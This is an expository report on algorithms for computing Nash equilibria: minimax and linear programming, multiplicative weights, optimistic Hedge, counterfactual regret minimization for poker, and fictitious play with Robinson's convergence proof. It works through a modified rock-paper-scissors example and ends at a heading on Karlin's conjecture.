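# Computing equilibria in large games: fictitious play, double oracle and the cost of adding players

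## What is a normal-form game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A normal-form game, or strategic-form game, is game theory's most basic model of a situation in which each decision-maker's result depends on what all of them do. The players choose once and simultaneously, and a table lists what each of them receives under every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a way of playing from which no player can profit by changing alone. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) proved that every finite game has at least one, but the proof gives no practical way to find it. Researchers began looking for algorithms to find equilibria in games such as poker, and the search now extends to "empirical games", payoff tables that AI researchers build by playing whole trained agents against one another. How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends mostly on whether the players'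 interests are strictly opposed and on how many players there are.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has n players. Each player has a finite list of options, called pure strategies. To keep the formulas short, every player has the same number s of them. A profile is one choice of strategy for every player, and the payoff table gives every player's payoff at every profile. Payoffs already account for attitudes to risk, so each player wants the highest expected payoff.

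The running example is rock-paper-scissors with one change. A win with rock is worth 2, any other win is worth 1, and the loser loses the same amount. The table lists the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the player who picks the column receives the negative of each number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

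The game belongs to a family that *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies for other reasons. The strategies in these games form a cycle in which each one beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and each win has its own positive weight.

A game is zero-sum if the payoffs add up to zero at every profile, as they do here. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players may have some interests in common. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) gives the example of two friends, Alice and Bob, who each pick a restaurant. They want to eat together, but Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai. If both choose Italian, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both choose Thai, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

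Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, the players draw from their distributions independently. Dropping independence leads to the correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a whole profile and tells each player their own part of it. A player's payoff from a set of mixed strategies is the average of their payoffs in the table, each weighted by the probability of its profile.

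### Best responses

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other players do. If the column player in the running example plays each strategy with probability 1/3, rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3, paper earns 0, and scissors earns −1/3. Rock is therefore the only best response.

*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) proves that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is also a best response. This is because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So although a player has infinitely many mixed strategies, checking whether one is a best response only requires computing the payoffs of the s pure strategies and seeing whether it puts any weight on one that pays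 less than the largest.

The same test works for any number of players. With two players, a strategy's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, but with three or more it involves products of the other players' probabilities, so the equilibrium equations are polynomial instead of linear.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently mixed strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In the running example both players play rock with probability 1/4, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/4. To verify this, compute what each pure strategy earns against that mix:

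- rock: 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · (−1) + 1/4 · 2 = 0
- paper: 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · (−1) = 0
- scissors: 1/4 · (−2) + 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0

All three earn the same, so every strategy is a best response, including the mix itself. Neither player can gain by changing.

The game has no other equilibrium. It treats both players alike, so a player who copies the opponent's mix expects zero. Neither player can therefore expect less than zero at an equilibrium, and since the payoffs add up to zero, both expect zero. So no pure strategy earns more than zero against either player's mix. Write r, p and c for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in that mix. Rock earns 2c − p, paper earns r − c and scissors earns p − 2r, and none of these can be positive. So 2c ≤ p ≤ 2r ≤ 2c, which means p = 2r = 2c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, rock and scissors must each have probability 1/4 and paper 1/2.

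A bigger prize for rock leads to more paper and leaves rock at 1/4, below its share in the ordinary game, because a player's equilibrium mix has to leave the *opponent* with nothing to exploit. When the prize for rock is bigger, it takes more paper to make rock unattractive.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any combination of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule adds to the probability of each pure strategy the amount the player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero, then rescales the player's probabilities to add up to 1. In the running example, if both players start from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, the only gain is 1/3 for rock, and the rule moves each player to 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. The rule is a continuous map from the set of all mixed-strategy combinations to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point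 theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged.

Such a point must be an equilibrium. Every player's mix contains some strategy that earns no more than the mix as a whole, so that strategy's gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, the division would shrink the first strategy's probability and the point would move. A point that stays put therefore has no positive gains. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that the point exists, and the argument doesn't show that repeating the rule will lead to it. Complexity theorists eventually introduced a separate class, PPAD, to describe how hard it is to find an object whose existence is proved by this kind of argument.

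### What counts as a solution

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has the same expected payoff at every equilibrium, so it hardly matters which one an algorithm finds. It does matter in the two friends' game, which has three equilibria. Both going Italian is one, and both going Thai is another. In the third, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they eat apart 5/9 of the time. Each then expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either friend gets at the other two equilibria, even when eating at their less preferred restaurant.

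In his 1951 paper, Nash called a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that players who each pick their part from different equilibria still end up at an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games always have this property. The restaurant game does not, because if Alice follows the Italian equilibrium and Bob the Thai one, both eat alone. Computer scientists usually use "solving a game" in a weaker sense, to mean finding any one equilibrium, and this report does the same from here on. Finding one equilibrium doesn't show which one real players would reach, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the answer as a prediction or a ranking.

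### Approximate equilibria and the duality gap

A two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, as Roughgarden notes, but a three-player game may not. Nash worked out a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has the first player open on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction. He added that analysis of much more complex games "might only be feasible using approximate computational methods".

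The usual approximation is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of independently mixed strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The size of ε depends on the scale of the payoffs, so Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, require all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Games can be rescaled to this range without changing any player's preferences, by adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs and multiplying them by a positive number. In the running example, this means adding 2 to every payoff and dividing by 4. If both players play 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, each could gain 1/3 in the original units by switching to rock, or 1/12 after rescaling, so the uniform mix is a 1/12-approximate equilibrium. Roughgarden instead scales payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, which gives ε = 1/6 for the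 same strategies, so two values of ε can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

Strategies can have a small ε and still be far from every exact equilibrium, because ε measures only how much a player could gain by changing strategy. For example, a player might have two strategies with payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, whatever the others do. In every exact equilibrium this player always picks the second, but a player who always picks the first loses only 0.01.

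For two-player zero-sum games there is a second measure, the duality gap, which is what both players together could gain by switching to best responses. Let A be the table of payoffs to the row player, x the row player's mix and y the column player's. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, write the gap as

gap(x, y) = max over rows i of (Ay)ᵢ − min over columns j of (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

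The first term is the most the row player could earn against y. The second is the lowest payoff the column player could hold the row player to, given x. The players' current payoff appears in neither term because it is subtracted in the row player's gain and added in the column player's. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. For the uniform mix in the running example, it is 1/3 − (−1/3) = 2/3 in the original units. On a common payoff scale, a gap of δ means that neither player can gain more than δ by switching strategies, and an ε-approximate equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε. In this setting it therefore makes little difference whether an algorithm reports the gap or ε.

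### The size of the table

With n players and s strategies each, there are s choices for the first player, s for the second and so on, which makes s^n profiles. Each profile needs a payoff for every player, so the table holds n · s^n numbers.

| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Numbers in the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
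| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^11 |
| 20 | 10 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |

(In a two-player zero-sum game half of the numbers are redundant, since each player's payoff is the negative of the other's.)

Adding players enlarges the payoff table much faster than adding strategies does. If two players double their strategies, the table grows fourfold. If one more player with ten strategies joins a ten-player game, the table grows elevenfold. At eight bytes per number, the table for ten players with ten strategies each takes up 800 gigabytes. Two players would need about 224,000 strategies each to fill as much space. An equilibrium of the ten-player game is only 100 probabilities, ten for each player, but checking it can require every number in the table.

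### Polynomial time, and in what

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough line between problems that remain manageable as they grow and problems that do not. A claim that a method finds equilibria "in polynomial time" is therefore meaningful only if it is clear what the input is.

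The size of a game can be measured by the number of strategies per player s, the number of players n, or the length of the payoff table, N = n · s^n. (Strictly, the length also counts the digits of each payoff.) With two players, N is 2s², so an algorithm that takes s³ steps takes (N/2)^1.5 steps, and any fixed power of s is also a fixed power of N, up to a constant factor. The same holds for any other fixed number of players. Papers on two-player games can therefore state running times in s without causing confusion.

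When n is large, an algorithm can be fast relative to the table size N but slow relative to n. Reading the whole table once takes time linear in N, which is exponential in n. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both n and s would not have time to read most of the table. For ten players with ten strategies each, n³ · s³ is a million steps, while the table has 10^11 numbers. So "tractable for many players" can mean that the work is proportional to the size of an enormous table or, much more strongly, that the work stays small as the table grows exponentially. Differences in notation make these claims easy to confuse. Babichenko and colleagues use n for the number of players, while Lazarsfeld and colleagues use it for the number of strategies, so "polynomial in n" would mean something different in each paper.

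The strong claim needs a source of payoffs other than the full table. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026), a paper on the complexity of not playing one's worst response, uses circuit games, in which a small logical circuit takes a profile as input and computes a player's payoff. With ten players and ten strategies each, a profile fits in 40 bits. Graphical games are another option. In these, each player's payoff depends only on the choices of a few neighbours. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) contains a three-player example that needs 27 numbers in graphical form and 81 in the full table.

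A shorter input makes polynomial time harder to achieve. One example is the search for a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Given the full table, an algorithm can go through all s^n profiles and compare each player's payoff with the payoffs from that player's s − 1 other strategies. This takes fewer than s · N comparisons, which is polynomial in N. For a graphical game, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-complete even when every player has two strategies, at most two neighbours, and payoffs that take only two values.

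## Why can two-player zero-sum games be solved quickly?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the worst one for the player. A player can therefore find an equilibrium strategy by preparing for the worst case, without guessing what the opponent wants. This turns the search for an equilibrium into two optimisation problems, one for each player, of a kind that computers routinely solve.

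### The minimax theorem

Suppose the row player has to announce a mix x before the column player chooses. The column player will reply with whichever column is worst for the row player, so announcing x secures the smallest entry of Aᵀx, and the best announcement makes that smallest entry as large as possible. If the column player has to announce a mix y first, the row player gets the largest entry of Ay, and the column player's best announcement makes that as small as possible. Replying second can't hurt, so the row player does at least as well in this case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the row player does no better, either:

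max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

This common number is the value of the game. In the running example, a player who announces a pure strategy can be beaten, because rock loses 1 to paper, paper loses 1 to scissors and scissors loses 2 to rock. A player who announces the mix 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 breaks even, because every reply to it earns zero on average, so the value of this game is zero.

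The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of mixes that attain the two sides of the equation. If x secures at least the value v against every reply, and y holds the row player to at most v, then neither player can gain by changing. For the converse, suppose the row player's mix does not secure v. If the row player is getting less than v, switching to a mix that secures v is a gain. If the row player is getting v or more, the column player has a reply that pushes the payoff below v. In both cases one player gains by changing, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Every equilibrium of such a game therefore gives the same payoffs, and if the players take their mixes from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

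### A linear program for each player

The row player's problem is to find the mix with the best worst case. As Roughgarden sets it out, this is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns:

maximise v
subject to v ≤ (Aᵀx)ⱼ for every column j,
with the entries of x non-negative and adding up to 1.

In the running example, write r, p and c for the row player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The row player earns p − 2c if the opponent plays rock, c − r if the opponent plays paper, and 2r − p if the opponent plays scissors. So v can be at most each of these. Now take a quarter of the first constraint, half of the second and a quarter of the third, and add them:

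v ≤ ¼(p − 2c) + ½(c − r) + ¼(2r − p) = 0.

The terms on the right cancel, so no mix can guarantee more than zero. The mix 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 makes all three payoffs zero, so it guarantees zero and solves the program.

The weights that proved the upper bound are the column player's equilibrium mix, and this happens in every such game. For any column mix y, multiplying constraint j by yⱼ and adding up gives v ≤ xᵀAy, which is at most the largest entry of Ay. Each mix of the column player therefore puts a ceiling on what the row player can secure. The lowest ceiling is the solution of a second program:

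minimise w
subject to w ≥ (Ay)ᵢ for every row i,
with the entries of y non-negative and adding up to 1.

The row and column players' worst-case problems are linear programs that are duals of each other. The strong duality theorem of linear programming states that their optimal values are equal, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem. Von Neumann's original proof used a fixed-point argument. Roughgarden quotes George Dantzig's account of bringing linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, when von Neumann told him he conjectured that it was equivalent to the theory of games, on which he had just written a book. Dantzig proposed a way to turn any linear program into a zero-sum game, though *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) notes that this direction took some decades to establish. So a general method for zero-sum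 games can't be much easier than linear programming.

Each program has s + 1 unknowns and s inequalities, not counting those that keep probabilities non-negative. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the length of the input, so an exact equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in s and the number of digits in the payoffs.

The first step of the derivation used the conflict of interest, by having the column player pick the reply that hurts the row player most. In the restaurant game from the previous section, Bob has no wish to hurt Alice. Solving Alice's worst-case program gives a mix in which she goes to the Italian restaurant with probability 1/3. This guarantees her an expected payoff of 2/3, but she does not play that mix in any of the game's three equilibria.

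### Multiplicative weights and regret

Solving a linear program exactly is slow when the table is very large. If an approximate answer is good enough, both players can instead run a simple learning rule against each other, known as multiplicative weights, exponential weights or Hedge:

1. Give each pure strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play the mix whose probabilities are proportional to the weights.
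3. Compute what each pure strategy would have earned against the opponent's mix in that round.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(η · payoff), where η is a small positive learning rate, and return to step 2.

In the running example with η = 0.3, both players start at 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. Rock would have earned 1/3, paper 0 and scissors −1/3, so the weights become e^0.1, 1 and e^−0.1, and the next mix is about 0.367, 0.332, 0.301. Paper has a positive payoff against that mix because rock has become more common, and the next mix is about 0.397, 0.338, 0.266. A strategy's weight depends only on its total payoff so far, and a larger η makes the player follow the totals more closely. As η grows without bound, the player puts everything on the strategy with the highest total, which is fictitious play.

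Regret measures how well such a rule does. After T rounds, a player's regret is the total payoff of the best single strategy in hindsight minus the player's total expected payoff. Regret uses a single fixed strategy for comparison because no player can compete with the best sequence of choices. In Roughgarden's example, an adversary flips a coin each round to decide which of two strategies will earn a payoff.

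The regret of multiplicative weights has a short proof. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let G be the player's expected total and G* the total of the best single strategy. The weights add up to s at the start. After T rounds the best strategy alone has weight e^(ηG*), so the sum is at least that. In each round, the sum of the weights grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(η · payoff) under the current mix, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, caps this factor at e^(η · expected payoff + η²/8). Multiplying the factors together gives

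e^(ηG*) ≤ s · e^(ηG + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

G* − G ≤ (ln s)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln s / T), where it equals √(T ln s / 2). Regret per round is therefore at most √(ln s / (2T)), whatever the opponent does. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the method is no-regret.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that when both players have low regret, their average mixes are close to an equilibrium. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the mixes that the two players used over T rounds, and S for the row player's total expected payoff. The row player's regret is the best total any row would have earned, minus S. Since a row's total over the rounds is T times its payoff against ȳ,

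row player's regret = T · max over rows i of (Aȳ)ᵢ − S.

The column player loses S in total and would have lost the least by playing the best single column, so

column player's regret = S − T · min over columns j of (Aᵀx̄)ⱼ.

When the two are added, S cancels, and what remains is T times the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ). The gap of the averages is therefore exactly the sum of the two regrets divided by T. With multiplicative weights it is at most √(2 ln s / T), which falls to ε once

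T ≥ 2 ln s / ε².

For 1,000 strategies each and ε = 0.01, this is about 138,000 rounds. For a million strategies it is only twice as many, about 276,000, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of s. Accuracy has a larger effect, since one more decimal place multiplies the rounds by 100. The same expression, log s / ε², also gives the number of pure strategies that need mixing in an approximate equilibrium, by a sampling argument that covers general-sum games too.

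The argument also proves the minimax theorem without linear programming duality or fixed-point theorems. The minimax and maximin values differ by at most the duality gap of any pair of mixed strategies, and low-regret play makes that gap as small as desired, so the two values are equal.

The proof needs S to cancel, and in a general-sum game it doesn't, because the players add up different payoffs. It also needs a row's average payoff to equal its payoff against the opponent's average mix. That is true with one opponent, but with two, payoffs involve products of the opponents' probabilities. The average of a product is not the product of the averages, so the proof fails for three players even if the game is zero-sum. It still works for some many-player games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for zero-sum polymatrix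 games, where each player uses one strategy in separate two-player games against several neighbours and everybody's payoffs add up to zero.

### Optimistic methods and the best known rates

Against an arbitrary opponent, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(T log s) over T rounds. If payoffs are coin flips, every method earns zero on average, while the luckiest of the s strategies ends up ahead by about that much. When two copies of a learning rule play each other, however, each changes its mix slowly, so last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's.

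Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast by counting the latest payoff twice. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) explains why this works. A player's regret grows with how much the payoffs change from round to round, and they change only when the opponent changes strategy. The bound on the opponent's regret contains a negative term that grows in size with those same changes. If the learning rates are small enough, the terms cancel when the regrets are added, and for payoffs between −1 and 1 the sum stays below 4 ln s + 1 however many rounds are played. The average strategies therefore have a gap of at most (4 ln s + 1)/T. In the example with 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, this reduces the number of rounds from 138,000 to about 1,430.

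Tsuchiya (2026) proved in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that no deterministic learning rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any pair of deterministic rules, he constructs a payoff table on which the sum of the regrets reaches a constant times log s, so the gap of the averages is at least of order log s / T. He builds the table while the two rules run. In each round he adds an adjustment that leaves the payoffs the players have already seen unchanged but keeps a good row and a good column hidden from them. About half of the remaining candidate rows and columns drop out each round, so the good ones can stay hidden for roughly log₂ s rounds. The finished table has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the difficulty doesn't come from finding the right probabilities.

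These guarantees apply to the players' average mixes. The mixes they use in each round can cycle or drift away from equilibrium, and under optimistic Hedge they can approach it arbitrarily slowly. Cai and colleagues fixed this by having each player play the running average of the mixes that the learning rule has recommended. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mix, a player can use the payoffs against two successive averages to calculate the payoffs against the opponent's latest hidden recommendation, then feed those to the rule. The mixes in use are then within order log s / T of equilibrium at every round T.

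An algorithm can do better if it only has to output a good pair of mixes at the end and doesn't have to play well along the way. Its speed is usually measured in matrix-vector products, or queries. One query takes a pair of mixes and returns the payoff of every pure strategy against them, which is the information the players get in one round of learning. The best known bound was about 1/ε queries for some twenty years, until *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) lowered the exponent from 1 to 8/9. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) lowered it to 2/3 a few months later. The method relies on the fact that a query which brings the algorithm no closer to equilibrium must reveal something new about the payoff table, and the table contains a limited amount of information.

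| Method | Queries, leaving out constants and logarithms | At ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplicative weights | 1/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Mirror prox (2004), optimistic methods | 1/ε | 1,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | 1/ε^(8/9) | 464 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | 1/ε^(2/3) | 100 |

For large tables, the exponent 2/3 can't be improved. Kornowski and Shamir proved this for deterministic algorithms, and Wu and Fang's *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* extended the result to randomised ones in October 2026. For small tables the rate doesn't matter, because s queries are enough to read the whole table. Fewer queries don't necessarily mean a shorter running time, because the new algorithms do more work between queries. Karmarkar and colleagues leave faster running times to future work.

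### When the rules are short and the table is enormous

All of these running times are in terms of s, and in a game played in stages s can be exponential in the length of the rules. Suppose a player in a simple card game receives one of 20 cards and then either bets or checks. A pure strategy specifies a move for each card, so the player has 2^20 = 1,048,576 pure strategies. If the opponent has as many, the table has 2^40 profiles, over a trillion, even though the rules are short. Ten more cards would multiply each player's number of pure strategies by 1,024.

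Multiplicative weights still needs few rounds here, since ln(2^20) is only about 14. But it updates a million weights in each round, and the linear program has a million unknowns. Neither method runs in time polynomial in the size of the rules.

The natural way to write such a game is as a tree, with a node for each point where a player or chance moves and a payoff at each leaf. Players can't always tell nodes apart. In poker, for example, a player has to act the same way at nodes that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A set of nodes that the player moving there can't distinguish is called an information set. In the card game, the player in question has 20 information sets.

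A player could then store just one probability for each move at each information set, 40 numbers in all. But reaching a leaf may require several moves by the same player, so the payoff contains products of that player's own probabilities and is not linear in them. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel solved this in the 1990s with the sequence form, which makes the products themselves the unknowns. It has one unknown for each sequence of moves a player can make on the way down the tree, equal to the product of the player's probabilities along that sequence.

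In a small example from MIT lecture slides, a player makes an opening move with probability 0.1 and then chooses between two further moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The sequence form stores 0.1, 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8) and 0.02 (0.1 × 0.2). If chance deals the right cards with probability 1/6 and the opponent's sequence has the value 0.4, play reaches the leaf with probability 1/6 × 0.08 × 0.4, or about 0.005. Each player contributes a single number to this product, so the expected payoff again has the form xᵀAy, with one row or column per sequence. The condition that probabilities add up to 1 becomes several linear conditions. The empty sequence has the value 1, no value is negative, and the values of the sequences that continue from an information set add up to the value of the sequence that led there, as in 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1.

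These conditions make sense only if a single sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set. Perfect recall, the assumption that players never forget their own moves or anything they once knew, guarantees this. Koller and Megiddo had shown that without perfect recall, finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games.

The worst-case linear program still works with one change. The opponent's reply is now a plan through the tree, so the row player's program has one unknown for each of the opponent's information sets, equal to the payoff the opponent will concede from there on. For each move the opponent can make there, a constraint keeps the unknown from exceeding what the opponent would concede by making that move. In the card game, the player's mix is 41 numbers (two per card and one for the empty sequence) instead of a million, and the size of the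 whole program is proportional to the size of the tree.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

The game tree can also be too large. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker variant with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 states, and researchers using linear programming had to shrink it to about 10^7. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved much larger versions in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) by applying no-regret learning separately at each information set.

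Counterfactual regret minimization keeps a running score for each move at each information set. Each round, the score changes by how much more the move would have earned than the player's current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would let the player reach that information set if the player did everything possible to get there. In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive scores in proportion to those scores, or among all moves with equal probability if no score is positive. The method has no learning rate to tune.

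The method works because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues' bound on the average regret is linear in the number of information sets, grows with the square root of the number of moves at each, and falls as 1/√T over T rounds. The players' average strategies again form an approximate equilibrium, but at each information set, each round is weighted by the probability that the player's own strategy would reach it. This is the same as averaging in the sequence form.

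Zinkevich and colleagues tested counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em that sorts hands into groups, leaving 1.65 × 10^12 states and 57 million information sets. Each round samples the cards and visits only 18,496 states. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. An opponent in the real game might find weaknesses that the grouping hides. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant, CFR+, to solve the full game almost exactly.

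## How does fictitious play work, and how slow can it be?

Fictitious play is one of the earliest iterative methods for solving zero-sum games, and it is simpler than the no-regret methods. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation. In each round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past strategies as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. The output is the two players' final frequencies.

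### Brown's rule, round by round

Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' frequencies after t rounds. The row player picks a row i with the largest entry in Aȳ, the column player picks a column j with the smallest entry in Aᵀx̄, and the frequencies become

x̄ ← (t · x̄ + eᵢ)/(t + 1) and ȳ ← (t · ȳ + eⱼ)/(t + 1),

where eᵢ is the mix that plays strategy i with certainty. The first choices are arbitrary. If several strategies tie as best responses, any of them will do, and this freedom turned out to matter a great deal.

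In practice, each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned against the opponent's plays so far. When the opponent plays a column, the row player adds that column of the table to the totals and finds the largest. This takes about s additions per round, whereas computing the payoffs against a general mix takes about s² multiplications.

In the running example, suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they make the same choice in every round and have the same totals. The gap is then twice the largest total divided by the number of rounds.

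| Round | Both play | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors | Duality gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Paper | −4 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.50 |
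| 9 | Rock | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.40 |
| 11 | Rock | 2 | 1 | −4 | 0.36 |
| 12 | Rock | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0.33 |

After twelve rounds the frequencies are 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, still some way from the equilibrium of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The gap falls unevenly, jumping in round 5, when the largest total rises from 1 to 2, and again in round 13, when that total rises to 3 and the gap goes back up to 0.46.

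The pattern continues with longer runs. In the c-th cycle both players play rock 4c − 3 times, paper 8c − 4 times and scissors 4c − 1 times. After C full cycles they have played 8C² rounds and the largest total is 2C, so the gap is 1/(2C), which equals √(2/t). Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 50 cycles, or 20,000 rounds. By then the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors are 0.2475, 0.5 and 0.2525, although both players have just chosen scissors 199 times in a row.

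So the frequencies approach equilibrium while the play stays completely predictable. An opponent who knew the rule could beat a fictitious player in every round. In the running example, the fictitious player would lose at least 1 per round, while some fixed strategy would have at least broken even, so regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Fictitious play is therefore not a no-regret method, and the argument that low regret on both sides gives a small gap does not apply to it. Any proof of convergence has to use the fact that both players follow the same rule.

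Brown's version differs slightly from the modern one. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update alternately, so the second player takes the first player's latest move into account.

### Robinson's convergence proof

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that the gap goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Her proof covers both the simultaneous and the alternating version, and she remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

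Let G be t times the duality gap. G equals the row player's largest total minus the smallest of the corresponding column totals. Robinson proved by induction on the size of the table that G grows more slowly than t. In a table with one row and one column, G is always zero. For a larger table, let a be the largest payoff in absolute value, and divide the rounds into blocks of L. One of two things happens in each block.

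- Every row and every column is a best response at some moment in the block. Each total was then level with the leading one at some point in the last L rounds. No total can change by more than a per round, so they are all still close together at the end of the block, and G is at most 4aL.
- Some row or column is never a best response in the block. Deleting it would change nothing, so the players are in effect playing on a smaller table. By the induction assumption, L can be large enough that G grows by less than εL/2 during any such block.

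At the end of the last block in which every row and column had its turn, G was at most 4aL. It has grown by less than ε/2 per round since then, so G is less than 4aL + εt/2. Once t reaches 8aL/ε, that bound is at most εt, so the gap is below ε.

The proof also bounds the speed of convergence, as Shapiro worked out in 1958. The block length L is the number of rounds that a smaller table needs to reach accuracy ε/2, so each row or column that the induction removes multiplies the number of rounds by something of order 1/ε. A table with m rows and n columns (here n counts columns, not players) takes m + n − 2 removals to reduce to a single entry. The number of rounds is then of order (1/ε)^(m+n−2), so the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten strategies, this bound is of order t^(−1/18), and making the gap ten times smaller could take 10^18 times as many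 rounds.

Robinson's theorem says that the frequencies get close to the set of equilibria. If the set contains more than one point, they need not settle on any of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, constructs the table

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

in which the column player's equilibrium strategy is column 3, and the row player is at equilibrium with any probability of row 1 between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the row player has recently been choosing row 2. As long as the frequency of row 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, the column player answers with column 3, which pays both rows the same and gives the row player no reason to change. Row 2 therefore continues until the frequency of row 1 drops below 1/4. The column player then switches to column 1 for a while, the row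 player switches to row 1, and the frequency drifts all the way back up to 3/4. The gap goes to zero, but the frequency swings back and forth for ever. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule prevents this when one player's equilibria fill a region of positive size and all use every strategy, provided that the player starts outside the region.

### Karlin's conjecture and the choice between ties

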